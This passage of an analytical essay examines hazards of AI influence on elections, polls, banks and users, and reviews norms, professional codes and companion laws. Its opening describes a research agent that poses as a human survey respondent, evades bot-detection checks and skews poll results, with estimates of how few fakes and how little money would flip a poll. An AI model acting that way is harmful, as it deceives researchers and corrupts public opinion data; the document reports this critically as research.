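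Opinion surveys may be easier to corrupt than consultations, because a small number of fakes can be enough. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent has an invented identity, including an age, income, education and home state, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It waits as long as a person would need to read each question and types one key at a time, with typos. Westwood tested it 300 times on each of 20 questions designed to catch bots and inattentive people, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined nearly all tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as reciting the Constitution.

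Westwood then told the agent to favour one party while reporting its assigned political affiliation truthfully. The share of its answers supporting the Republican candidate for president in 2028 changed from 38% without that instruction to 97% or 1% with it, depending on which party it was told to favour. Because the agent still reported a plausible mix of affiliations, a pollster who checked only the make-up of the sample would have noticed nothing odd.

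Sabotaging a close poll takes few fake respondents. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so adding 17 fake respondents who support the trailing candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fakes, depending on the poll, could have reversed the lead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The fakes would first have had to join a survey company's panel and be invited to take the poll. Polls that contact people at randomly chosen phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

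Survey researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected in a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so others can't verify the results. One of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

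Tests of real platforms partly support both sides. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used the company's own detection tool. The study found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were probably not written by humans, but about 16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) were suspect. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

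Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their tests for detecting AI responses and first tried them on 211 people in person. Of those people, 2.4% failed, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on a panel run by Qualtrics and 41% on MTurk. Some of these failures may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. MTurk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more acceptable than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspected AI responses.

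The tests caught every agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were. One agent, built with full knowledge of them, was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while a participant earned only $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that it couldn't make money, but someone who wanted to distort a poll wouldn't need it to. At that price, 52 fake respondents would cost about $324, not counting the trouble of getting them into the panel. Controlling entry to the panel is therefore a more important safeguard than the cost of running an agent.

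### Obstructed participation

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to show that such a call costs much less to make than to trace and correct. The caller meant to keep people from voting, but a chatbot can do the same by accident if it gives them the wrong deadline.

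Voting rules are easy to get wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between American states, counties and precincts, and change with each election. Someone who relies on an answer that was correct two years ago can lose the chance to vote.

Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven AI platforms before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers asked the platforms about 63 close races, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a necessary step. Error rates on the how-to-vote questions were about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. Claude gave registration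 deadlines later than the real ones for one district in Michigan. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for NPR. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny.

An independent test in June 2026 had similar results. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and about another 16% left out something a voter could need. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's model did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. The figures are not a national average, because the researchers deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through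 developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users get.

These errors harm each person who loses her vote because of them, and they become a collective hazard when they affect some groups of voters more than others. Suppose 200,000 people ask a chatbot how to vote, 5.9% get a misleading answer, and one in ten of those acts on it. About 1,200 people lose their vote. The winner stays the same if they would have voted like everyone else, but could change if most of them belong to a group that favours one candidate.

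The answers appear to be worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 18% of answers in Spanish were outdated or inaccurate, and only 55% were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In Gardner's test, the platforms failed to answer 32% of the questions about voting in Spanish, but only 14% of the same questions in English. Neither test measured whether people went on to vote, so nobody knows how many votes were lost because of the errors. Some voters will have checked with an election office, and some would have found the wrong date on an old web page anyway.

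In 2024, expert testers rated about half of the AI answers they examined as inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May 2026 study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Accuracy may have improved, but the tests used different questions and standards. A fairly simple remedy for this hazard is to take the facts from election officials instead of having a model piece them together. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a partnership with Democracy Works to show reliable information when Americans ask how or where to vote.

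### Lost trust

Voters took part in the 2020 US presidential election and officials counted their votes correctly. Courts rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits that disputed the result. But millions of Americans, including a large part of the losing side, refused to believe that Donald Trump had lost, and rioters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result.

AI could weaken acceptance of an election result even if it changed no votes. People tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. Someone who believes a chatbot told millions of her opponents how to vote may feel that their votes weren't really their own, and so see no reason to respect the result. Her belief would be hard to disprove because, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, conversations with AI are private. Rivals can read a biased newspaper article and reply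 to it, but if a losing candidate blames a chatbot, election officials have no public record of what it told voters.

The direct evidence for this route is weak, and some of it is reassuring. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as those about votes by noncitizens or insecure voting machines. The models usually refuted the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. They caution that real users often argue back over several turns, which could change the models' answers. Still, a chatbot that corrects a rumour about voting machines in a private conversation may help people accept the result of an election their side lost.

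Exaggerated warnings about AI can do damage too. Rothschild and colleagues worry that talk of an existential threat will discredit surveys that AI agents can hardly reach. Such warnings give politicians another reason to dismiss polls they dislike as fake.

### Newspapers, parties and better-informed voters

Newspapers and parties also influence many people at once. A party may tell its supporters how to vote on every question in a referendum, and this isn't generally considered a hazard. The jury theorem gives the same result whether 30 voters follow a chatbot or a newspaper, so a defender of the view can't object to shared influence in itself.

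One reply is that parties and newspapers compete in public. Readers usually know which side each one is on, and opponents can attack what it publishes. This difference is real, but it depends on how much competition there is. A country with a single powerful broadcaster has the same problem without AI, and the view implies that this is also a hazard. Competition between assistants would help. In the example of the 101 voters, dividing the 30 followers between two assistants with independent errors raises the majority's accuracy from 55% to 70%. Two assistants trained on much the same data would help less.

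A second objection is that AI may leave voters better informed. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight voters used chatbots to find political information around the 2024 British general election, and it found little evidence that this made people less informed. Chatbot users gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. In the United States, Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas. Some used an AI guide based on information from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia, and the others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences, and they reported less hostility between parties.

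These are substantial benefits, and an accurate assistant could improve the collective decision too. In the example, 30 voters who follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time raise the majority's accuracy from 84% to 90%. But an assistant that is right 75% of the time lowers it, so evidence that each user is better informed isn't enough to show that the collective decision has improved. Researchers would also have to measure whether users now make the same mistakes. Real voters' errors were already partly shared, so an assistant could probably improve the decision with lower accuracy than the example suggests.

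It is harder to settle who should judge the health of an election. Political opponents can agree that fake respondents and wrong deadlines are bad, but they will agree less easily on which widely shared opinions are errors. A company that tried to correct its users' shared political mistakes would be exercising the kind of power that structural critics fear. It seems safer to protect the process, for example by publishing how a model handles political questions and letting outsiders test it. According to The New Republic, the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may count as consumer fraud. That would address hidden steering, but not a slant the company never intended.

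### The run on the bank

A bank isn't a way of making collective decisions, but it also depends on people acting for unrelated reasons. Suppose the bank in E keeps enough cash to repay 50,000 customers on any one day. Normally about 5,000 withdraw their savings, one to buy a car and another to pay for a wedding. Because their reasons are unrelated, the bank can lend out the rest of its deposits. The assistant gave half a million people the same reason to withdraw on the same afternoon, so far more of them could ask for their money than the bank could repay.

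Human advisers have done this too. In March 2023, venture capital firms advised the start-ups they had invested in to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and were about to withdraw some $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank. Once the run began, each customer had good reason to join it.

Someone who holds the harm view could say that it already covers E, because many depositors lost access to their savings. But all the customers received the same warning, and it helped only those at the front of the queue. No test of a single conversation would have revealed the danger, nor would multiplying the risk to one customer by half a million.

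On the structural view, E is therefore a serious hazard, even though the warning was accurate and nobody was tricked. That doesn't mean the assistant should have kept quiet. If a customer asks whether her savings are safe, hiding the insured limit would bypass her judgement, and she might lose money she could have protected. The mistake was to send everyone the same warning at once without considering what they would do together. The bank could have told customers about the limit when they opened their accounts, or whenever a balance approached it, so that those who wanted to move money did so on different days. Regulators can also reduce the danger by insuring larger deposits and lending to sound banks that run short of cash, which gives customers less reason to rush.

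## The view that legal, professional and cultural norms set the line

On the fifth view, whether influence is hazardous depends on norms, the shared standards of conduct in a setting. Most people would not call a depositor's brother-in-law irresponsible for warning her about the insured limit and repeating the warning to everyone in his street. They expect more care from the bank, because customers trust it with their savings and it knows what happens when they all withdraw at once.

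### The same words from a campaigner and a doctor

A week before a referendum on hospital funding, a campaigner tells a woman on her doorstep that the local cancer ward may close if the measure fails, and asks her to vote yes. This is ordinary politics, but her oncologist would be abusing his position if he said the same thing while she waited for her scan results. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should not discuss politics with patients who are under emotional pressure from serious medical circumstances. A transcript would not show the difference between the two conversations unless it identified the speakers.

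Supporters of this view think the main terms of the other views are unclear without a standard for what is acceptable. "Undue" influence is more influence than is due, so the word means little until someone specifies how much is due. "Harm" is only slightly clearer. An examiner who fails a medical student seriously sets back the student's interests, but nobody calls the examiner a hazard, because exams exist to keep some people from practising medicine.

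Whether something counts as manipulative also depends on the setting. A poker player who bluffs deliberately causes a false belief, but the other players expect her to bluff. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie about material facts, but an official comment says that, by the conventions of negotiation, a claim about what settlement a client would accept doesn't usually count as a statement of material fact. A lawyer may therefore tell her opponent that her client won't take less than $50,000 when he would take $40,000, but she could lose her licence for lying to her own client about the size of an offer. Krook notes that the definition of manipulation also varies between fields. In medicine it may mean tricking a patient into consenting, and in law it may mean getting someone to trade a stock at an artificially inflated price.

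This view would explain why philosophers have had such trouble with the examples of job applicants who wear new suits and nurses who influence patients unnoticed. People already know that applicants dress up and that nurses soothe patients, so they judge these cases before they consult any theory.

Someone who thinks influence is wrong when it bypasses judgement, however, can accept every example above and say that norms matter only because they change what people know and have agreed to. Poker players, for instance, know that the others bluff, and they chose to play. The oncologist's patient is a better case for the norm view, since she may know exactly what he is doing and why.

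### What a norm can do

A norm can define a wrong, serve as evidence of one, or set a default that consent can alter.

Tennessee forbids campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. A canvasser who hands out leaflets 99 feet from the entrance breaks the law, but he could legally hand out the same leaflets two feet farther away. The two acts differ only in distance, so the legal norm determines which one is wrong.

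Norms can also serve as evidence without being decisive. Under the American Bar Association's rules, a breach doesn't by itself entitle a client to damages, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard owed to the client. The lawyer can rebut this evidence by showing she had a good reason. The European Commission uses norms this way when it treats compliance with other laws as a sign that an AI system persuades lawfully.

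Medical confidentiality is mostly a default that the patient can waive. A doctor may not discuss a patient's test results with her husband unless she agrees. Some professional norms apply even when the person consents. American psychologists may not have sex with a current client, because the relationship itself makes the client's agreement unreliable.

How a developer can defend against a charge of breaking a norm depends on the kind of norm. The user's consent is a good defense if the norm is a default that users can waive, but a poor one if the norm is like the rule against therapists having sex with patients, which applies even when the patient consents. Showing that no damage was done may help if breaking the norm is only evidence of a wrong. It doesn't help if the norm is a fixed limit, such as a ban on canvassing within 100 feet of a polling place, because a canvasser at 99 feet has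 broken the rule even if no one was harmed.

### From privacy to influence

The best-developed theory of this kind is about privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that people mainly want their information to flow in ways that fit the setting, rather than to be kept secret. She calls this condition contextual integrity. She builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice, so that people may buy a car, for example, but shouldn't be able to buy a court's verdict.

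As *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains, a privacy norm has five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. When a patient tells her doctor that she is depressed, she expects him to keep it confidential. If he tells her employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and he has violated her privacy. The norms needn't be symmetrical. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) points out that a patient doesn't expect to hear about her doctor's illnesses.

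The scheme can be applied to influence if its parameters become who is influencing, who is being influenced, whose interests are at stake, which decision is involved, and what means are used. The oncologist may press his patient quite hard to accept chemotherapy. He may also write to a newspaper in favour of the hospital measure. He goes wrong only when he uses his role and her situation to influence a decision that has nothing to do with her treatment. Nissenbaum took a different approach to manipulation. With Susser and Roessler, she defined it as hidden influence, and that definition is the same in every setting.

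Under contextual integrity, the norms themselves are legitimate only if they support the purposes and values of their context. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) gives the example of medicine, whose norms should promote a healthy population while balancing the aims of doctors, patients and insurers. Established norms are presumed legitimate, but a new practice may replace them if it serves the context better.

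A therapy chatbot that answers at three in the morning breaks an established norm, since human therapists usually keep to fixed appointments, so there is a presumption against it. The presumption is weak if fixed appointments exist mainly because therapists need sleep. It is stronger if they also help clients learn to get through a bad night on their own, and the developer should then have to produce evidence that constant availability helps people recover.

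### Legal standards that leave room for judgement

Legislators can't foresee every trick, so much of the law on influence relies on open standards. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. Courts look to custom for the answer, but they can also overrule it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought most women who knew would choose a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. British courts had long asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. The Supreme Court asked instead whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have wanted to know.

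Under European consumer law, courts judge commercial practices by their effect on an imaginary average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. They must take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. In a 2000 case about a face cream with "lifting" in its name, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Germans might understand the word differently from consumers elsewhere, and left a German court to determine whether they did. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice added that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. An AI assistant's framing could therefore be unfair even if a perfectly rational customer would have ignored it.

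Open-ended legal standards adapt to new technology, but companies may not learn what the standards require until somebody sues. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose one such standard on chatbot companies, a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. To make the duty less vague, the group also proposes requiring companies to test for child safety and publish the results.

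The legal doctrine closest to this subject is undue influence, which lets English courts cancel a gift or contract. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had mortgaged his house, his only asset, to support his son's failing company. The bank's assistant manager brought the forms already filled in and knew that Bundy relied on the bank for advice. The Court of Appeal cancelled the mortgage because the bank had a stake in the deal and hadn't made sure that Bundy got independent advice.

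A person who wants to set aside a transaction for undue influence rarely has to prove what happened in private. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), she has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for explanation. The court then presumes undue influence unless the other party shows that she decided freely, usually because she had independent advice. The law presumes trust between doctor and patient, or solicitor and client, so she doesn't have to prove it in those cases. A small present to her doctor would not call for explanation, but signing over her house to him would.

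The presumption of undue influence doesn't depend on a wicked motive. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an elderly man had given nearly £300,000 to a woman who looked after him. The Court of Appeal cancelled the gift and said it could do so even if she had done nothing wrong. The doctrine therefore suits AI unusually well, because a court wouldn't have to decide whether a model intended anything. The court would still have to accept that trust in a company's assistant can count as trust in the company, which seems plausible but hasn't been tested in court.

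### What professional codes would forbid an AI

Professions have codes that state what their members may not do to the people who rely on them. These codes apply to human professionals, so the last column of the table extends them to AI by analogy.

| Profession | What its rules forbid | What they would forbid an AI in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (American Medical Association) | Withholding information without the patient's knowledge or agreement; talking politics with patients in medical distress | Leaving out a treatment because a sponsor sells a rival one; bringing up an election after a diagnosis |
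| Therapists (American Psychological Association) | Exploiting clients; asking current clients for testimonials; continuing therapy that a client clearly no longer needs | Sending "I miss you" messages to a user who has recovered; asking her for a five-star review |
| Lawyers (American Bar Association) | Soliciting a large gift from an unrelated client; doing business with a client on unfair or undisclosed terms | Suggesting that a user who is drafting a will leave money to the developer |
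| Financial advisers (US investment adviser law) | Putting their own interests first; hiding conflicts of interest | Ranking funds by the fee they earn the bank without telling the customer |
| Lobbyists (EU Transparency Register) | Hiding whom they work for; seeking decisions dishonestly or through undue pressure | Writing to an official in the names of hundreds of invented citizens |

A lobbyist may argue only one side of an issue, but a doctor who did the same with a patient would breach professional ethics. The rule against continuing unnecessary therapy is particularly awkward for AI companies, because a subscription app loses income when a user gets better and cancels. A human therapist can fill the place from a waiting list and risks losing their licence if they break the rule.

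American states have begun to write rules for AI in these roles. In 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, although licensed therapists may use it for support tasks such as scheduling. The law exempts peer support and religious counselling, so comforting words that a volunteer may lawfully offer can be unlawful when they come from a product sold as therapy. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and limited how they advertise to users.

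Utah has also let AI programs do part of a doctor's job under supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a trial in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. An earlier Utah trial by Doctronic, described in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), covers renewals of 192 drugs, and physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients. Hospitals supervise junior doctors in a similar way, closely at first and less as they prove reliable.

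The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), includes some professional norms about influence. Nolla must label advertisements and disclose any deal to recommend a product, and it can't sell patients' data or use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. These rules are sensible, but a physician who reviews a prescription by checking only whether a cream suits a patient's skin wouldn't notice that the AI had frightened a teenager into wanting it.

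### Companion laws in China, California and New York

Chatbots that act as friends or lovers have no profession to borrow rules from, so governments have had to decide what a good artificial companion would be like. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not design a companion to replace real social contact, flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, or use emotional manipulation to get them to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Customer service is exempt, so the rules would not cover the bank's assistant.

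The Chinese law journal article *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of these rules with the laws that New York and California passed in 2025. The two American laws required companies to disclose that a companion is a machine and to respond to users who mention suicide, but otherwise largely left adults to decide how close to get to the companion. Xin calls this a procedural defence based on individual rational choice. In Xin's account, the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable people with families and friends, and is also meant to protect those relationships.

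The contrast has narrowed since, at least for children. From January 2027, a New York law bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include building emotional dependency and pretending to be human, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). California had dropped a clause against addictive rewards for minors from its 2025 law after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence was too weak. In September 2026, the state passed laws that require risk assessments and independent audits. The laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

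| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the companion is a machine | To all users, with reminders every two hours for those who seem dependent | To adults whom it could mislead; to known minors, with reminders every three hours | To all users, at the start and every three hours |
| Emotional dependence | No companion may induce it, whatever the user's age | Limits on sessions | Banned as a feature for under-18s from 2027 |
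| Romance and sex | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | No sexually explicit images for minors | No sexually explicit conversations with minors |
| Enforcement | Government agencies, with fines of up to about $30,000 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation under the 2025 law | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 under the 2026 law |

An AI companion that tries to make a lonely 40-year-old dependent on it would therefore break China's rules, but it probably wouldn't break either state's companion laws if it disclosed that it was an AI and handled any talk of suicide properly. ByteDance and Alibaba responded to China's rules before they took effect by withdrawing agents that users had created on Doubao and Qwen, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

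These laws are not a summary of what Chinese people and Americans think. Five government agencies wrote the Chinese rules, and American lawmakers had to consider the First Amendment and the technology lobby. Opinion also varies within China. The draft banned companions that imitate an elderly user's relatives, and Xin notes that the final text left out this ban. Some people presumably thought that a widow should be free to talk to an imitation of her late husband.

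### How judgements differ between societies

Surveys give more direct evidence. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a study of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, with 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether doctors should tell a patient that she has cancer that has spread. 88% of African Americans and 87% of European Americans said yes, compared with 65% of Mexican Americans and 47% of Korean Americans. Many of those who disagreed wanted the family to handle the news. Families in the same city could therefore differ on whether a doctor who kept the diagnosis from a patient was deceiving her or being tactful.

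Kang Lee and colleagues (1997) found a smaller difference among children aged 7 to 11 in China and Canada. Both groups condemned lying to hide a misdeed, but the Chinese children were more favourable to a child who lied to hide a good deed, apparently because they valued modesty. Support for nudges also varied across the eight countries that Cass Sunstein and colleagues surveyed. Majorities approved of most of the nudges listed, but support was overwhelming in China and South Korea and more cautious in Japan.

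None of these studies covered manipulation by an AI, and approval of a government's nudge may reflect trust in the government more than a view about influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested AI influence in India, the UK and the US, and found differences in how people responded, not in what they considered improper. The evidence suggests that societies agree about selfish lies but disagree more about kind ones, and about whether a decision belongs to a person or her family.

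### Outdated, foreign and unjust norms

Norms develop slowly, while AI models change every few months. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) makes this objection to contextual integrity. If a society considers it normal to post photographs online, the practice is acceptable under the theory, even after new software can turn those photographs into fake pornography. Xin cites a Harvard Business School study of companion apps, many of which respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make her feel guilty or hinting at what she will miss. If every app did this for ten years, users might come to expect it, and it could then count as normal too.

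Nissenbaum's test of legitimacy is the natural defence, because under it a common practice can still fail if it doesn't serve the purposes of its context. Making people feel guilty for leaving doesn't serve any purpose of friendship, however many apps do it. In *Montgomery*, the court applied the same idea to doctors. But this defence takes time, and in the meantime a developer may not be able to find out what the norm is.

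Klenk raises the possibility that, if what counts as manipulation depends on what people think, an AI system could change their minds about it. An AI companion that persuaded its users that jealousy is a sign of love would then have made its own jealous messages acceptable. That can't be right, so the standard must depend on more than the opinions of the people being influenced.

Norms also conflict across borders. When a student from Shanghai uses an AI companion made in California while in Berlin, Chinese, Californian or German norms could apply. Lawyers have long had to settle such conflicts for ordinary goods. In the EU, a company that directs its business at consumers in a country generally can't use its contract to take away the protections that country's law gives them. This rule settles which law applies but leaves open which culture's norms should apply. Blackhall's respondents all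 lived in the same city, so their answers don't show how norms vary from place to place.

The most serious objection is that norms can be unjust. In 1961 a survey by Donald Oken found that about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When other researchers repeated the question in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell. The earlier doctors weren't breaking their profession's norms, so on a simple version of the norm view they did nothing wrong. Political norms can be worse. China's rules for AI companions protect users from emotional manipulation, but they also ban content that promotes "historical nihilism", a term the Communist Party uses for accounts of the past it rejects. A chatbot that gave an honest account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could be breaking these rules.

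Relativism here is the view that each society's norms are right for that society and nobody can judge them from outside. The norm view doesn't have to go that far. Someone can think that a setting determines whether a bluff is a lie without thinking that it determines whether a government may falsify history. But once she judges norms by their purposes, she needs a way to judge the purposes too, and it is hard to see what she could use except people's interests, their control over their own lives, or something similar. The norm view then depends on the rival views that start from those standards.

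### An adviser without a licence

A doctor accepts duties when she takes up her profession, but an AI model has sworn no oath and holds no licence, so perhaps a doctor's norms don't apply to it. The question is hardest for general-purpose assistants. A user may ask one about a recipe, a rash and a divorce within ten minutes, and it isn't obvious when the assistant takes on a doctor's role. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello on whether a company like Doctronic bears the responsibility of the doctor it replaces. She said the courts have not worked that out, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

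In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) assigns the duties to the developer instead. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit, like a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance. Some people become fiduciaries by taking a job, and others because of how a relationship develops. Lange thinks developers can be in the second group because they control how an assistant behaves, users can't check whether it serves their interests, and users come to rely on it.

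Power and reliance aren't enough to create fiduciary duties, since employers have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. On Lange's account, a fiduciary also undertakes, sometimes implicitly, to act in the other person's interest. A developer does this by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user. Building the assistant for advice or companionship, inviting users to confide in it, and designing it for long-term use each strengthen the undertaking. If developer and deployer are different companies, each owes the duties for what it controls. Lange's account answers the objection about missing licences fairly well, because courts have often imposed fiduciary duties on people who never held a formal position.

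*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) is sympathetic to the proposal but acknowledges that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier plan to make online platforms fiduciaries. They argued that a company that makes its money from its users' attention can't be loyal to them, and that the flattering label could delay stronger regulation. Lange responds with a version that covers fewer companies and demands more of them. A developer should remove a conflict of interest if it can, prevent it from affecting users if it can't, and otherwise stop the activity. For a company whose income depends on keeping people talking, that could mean giving up its main product.

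### A common minimum

The usual compromise between universal and local standards is a minimum that applies everywhere, supplemented by local norms. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed such a scheme for multinational companies in the 1990s. Under their scheme, communities may set their own rules within a "moral free space", as long as members can object or leave and the rules don't violate a few fundamental principles, called hypernorms.

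The companion laws suggest what the minimum for AI might include. Governments as different as China's and California's require companies to disclose that a companion is a machine, act when a user may be at risk of suicide, and give children extra protection. Most professional codes would add a rule against hidden conflicts of interest. Above that minimum, countries could differ over whether adults may have virtual partners, or how bluntly a medical assistant should discuss a prognosis. On some of these questions, the assistant could follow local custom by default and let the user change it. Blackhall's findings support this, because opinion was almost evenly divided even among Korean Americans. Asking patients how much they want to know is therefore more accurate than guessing from their ethnicity.

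Agreement alone can't justify the minimum, since the doctors of 1961 also agreed with one another. Its rules need reasons, and the obvious ones are that people should know who is influencing them and should not come to serious harm. The compromise is therefore a mixture of views, in which judgement and harm set the minimum and local norms fill in the rest. This seems more defensible than letting norms decide everything, although it leaves hard cases at the boundary. Suppose a widow's community expects her sons to decide what she does with her money. An assistant that defers to the sons is following a local norm, but it may be helping them make a decision that should be hers. Asking her whether she wants them involved, in a conversation her sons can't read, would be safer.

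### The five-year account

The honest advice in variant C left the customer unable to pay for her care. Whether it broke a norm depends on the assistant's relationship to her.

If the assistant is a salesperson, it has probably done its job. Customers expect a bank to promote its own accounts, and courts usually treat a bank and its depositor as borrower and lender rather than as adviser and client. The assistant has to describe the account honestly, including the penalty for early withdrawal, but it generally doesn't have to find out whether she will need the money early.

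If the bank is a fiduciary, the same conversation looks much worse. Lange's duty of care includes a duty to investigate, and a fiduciary breaches it by not trying to learn an important fact that was available, even if the advice turns out well. For a retired customer considering a five-year commitment, that means asking about her health and likely expenses. An assistant that didn't ask has failed her, even though everything it wrote was true.

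The duty of loyalty concerns why the assistant recommended the account. Five-year deposits are useful to a bank because it can lend the money without worrying that depositors will want it back next month. If the bank trained the assistant to sell more of them, the assistant's judgement was conflicted, and for Lange the conflict is a breach whether or not anyone loses by it. He compares the bank to a trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from, which is wrong even if the business succeeds. By this standard, the bank wronged even the customers who were happy with the account.

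Suppose instead that the bank had no such incentive, and the assistant explained the penalty and asked whether she would need care, but she didn't yet know that she would. Even a fiduciary would then have done what it should, because the duty of care requires competent advice but not foresight.

A single question about savings probably wouldn't make the bank a fiduciary on Lange's account. The case is stronger if she has used the assistant every week for two years, told it about her late husband's debts and her bad hip, and followed its advice each time. She might then also be able to argue undue influence under English law. She trusted the bank, as Bundy did, and a court might think that locking up nearly all her savings at 78 calls for an explanation. If the bank couldn't show that she had decided freely, the court could cancel the agreement, and she would get her money back in time to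 pay for her care.

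## Whether manipulative technique predicts harm

A tester who read transcripts of the bank's assistant before its release could have spotted the invented deadline in variant B but would have found no trick in variant C's honest but ruinous advice. If tricks usually led to harm and honest advice rarely did, missing cases like variant C would hardly matter. People who judge influence by its process and people who judge it by its results would want to restrict nearly the same systems, and they could both use a count of tricks to identify them. El-Sayed and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they argued that manipulated people are more likely to choose badly.

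Testing the claim requires measuring both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do. Such a change counts as outcome harm only if it is also bad for the person.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. They ran studies on public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

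Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of the British studies, some gave their view on whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

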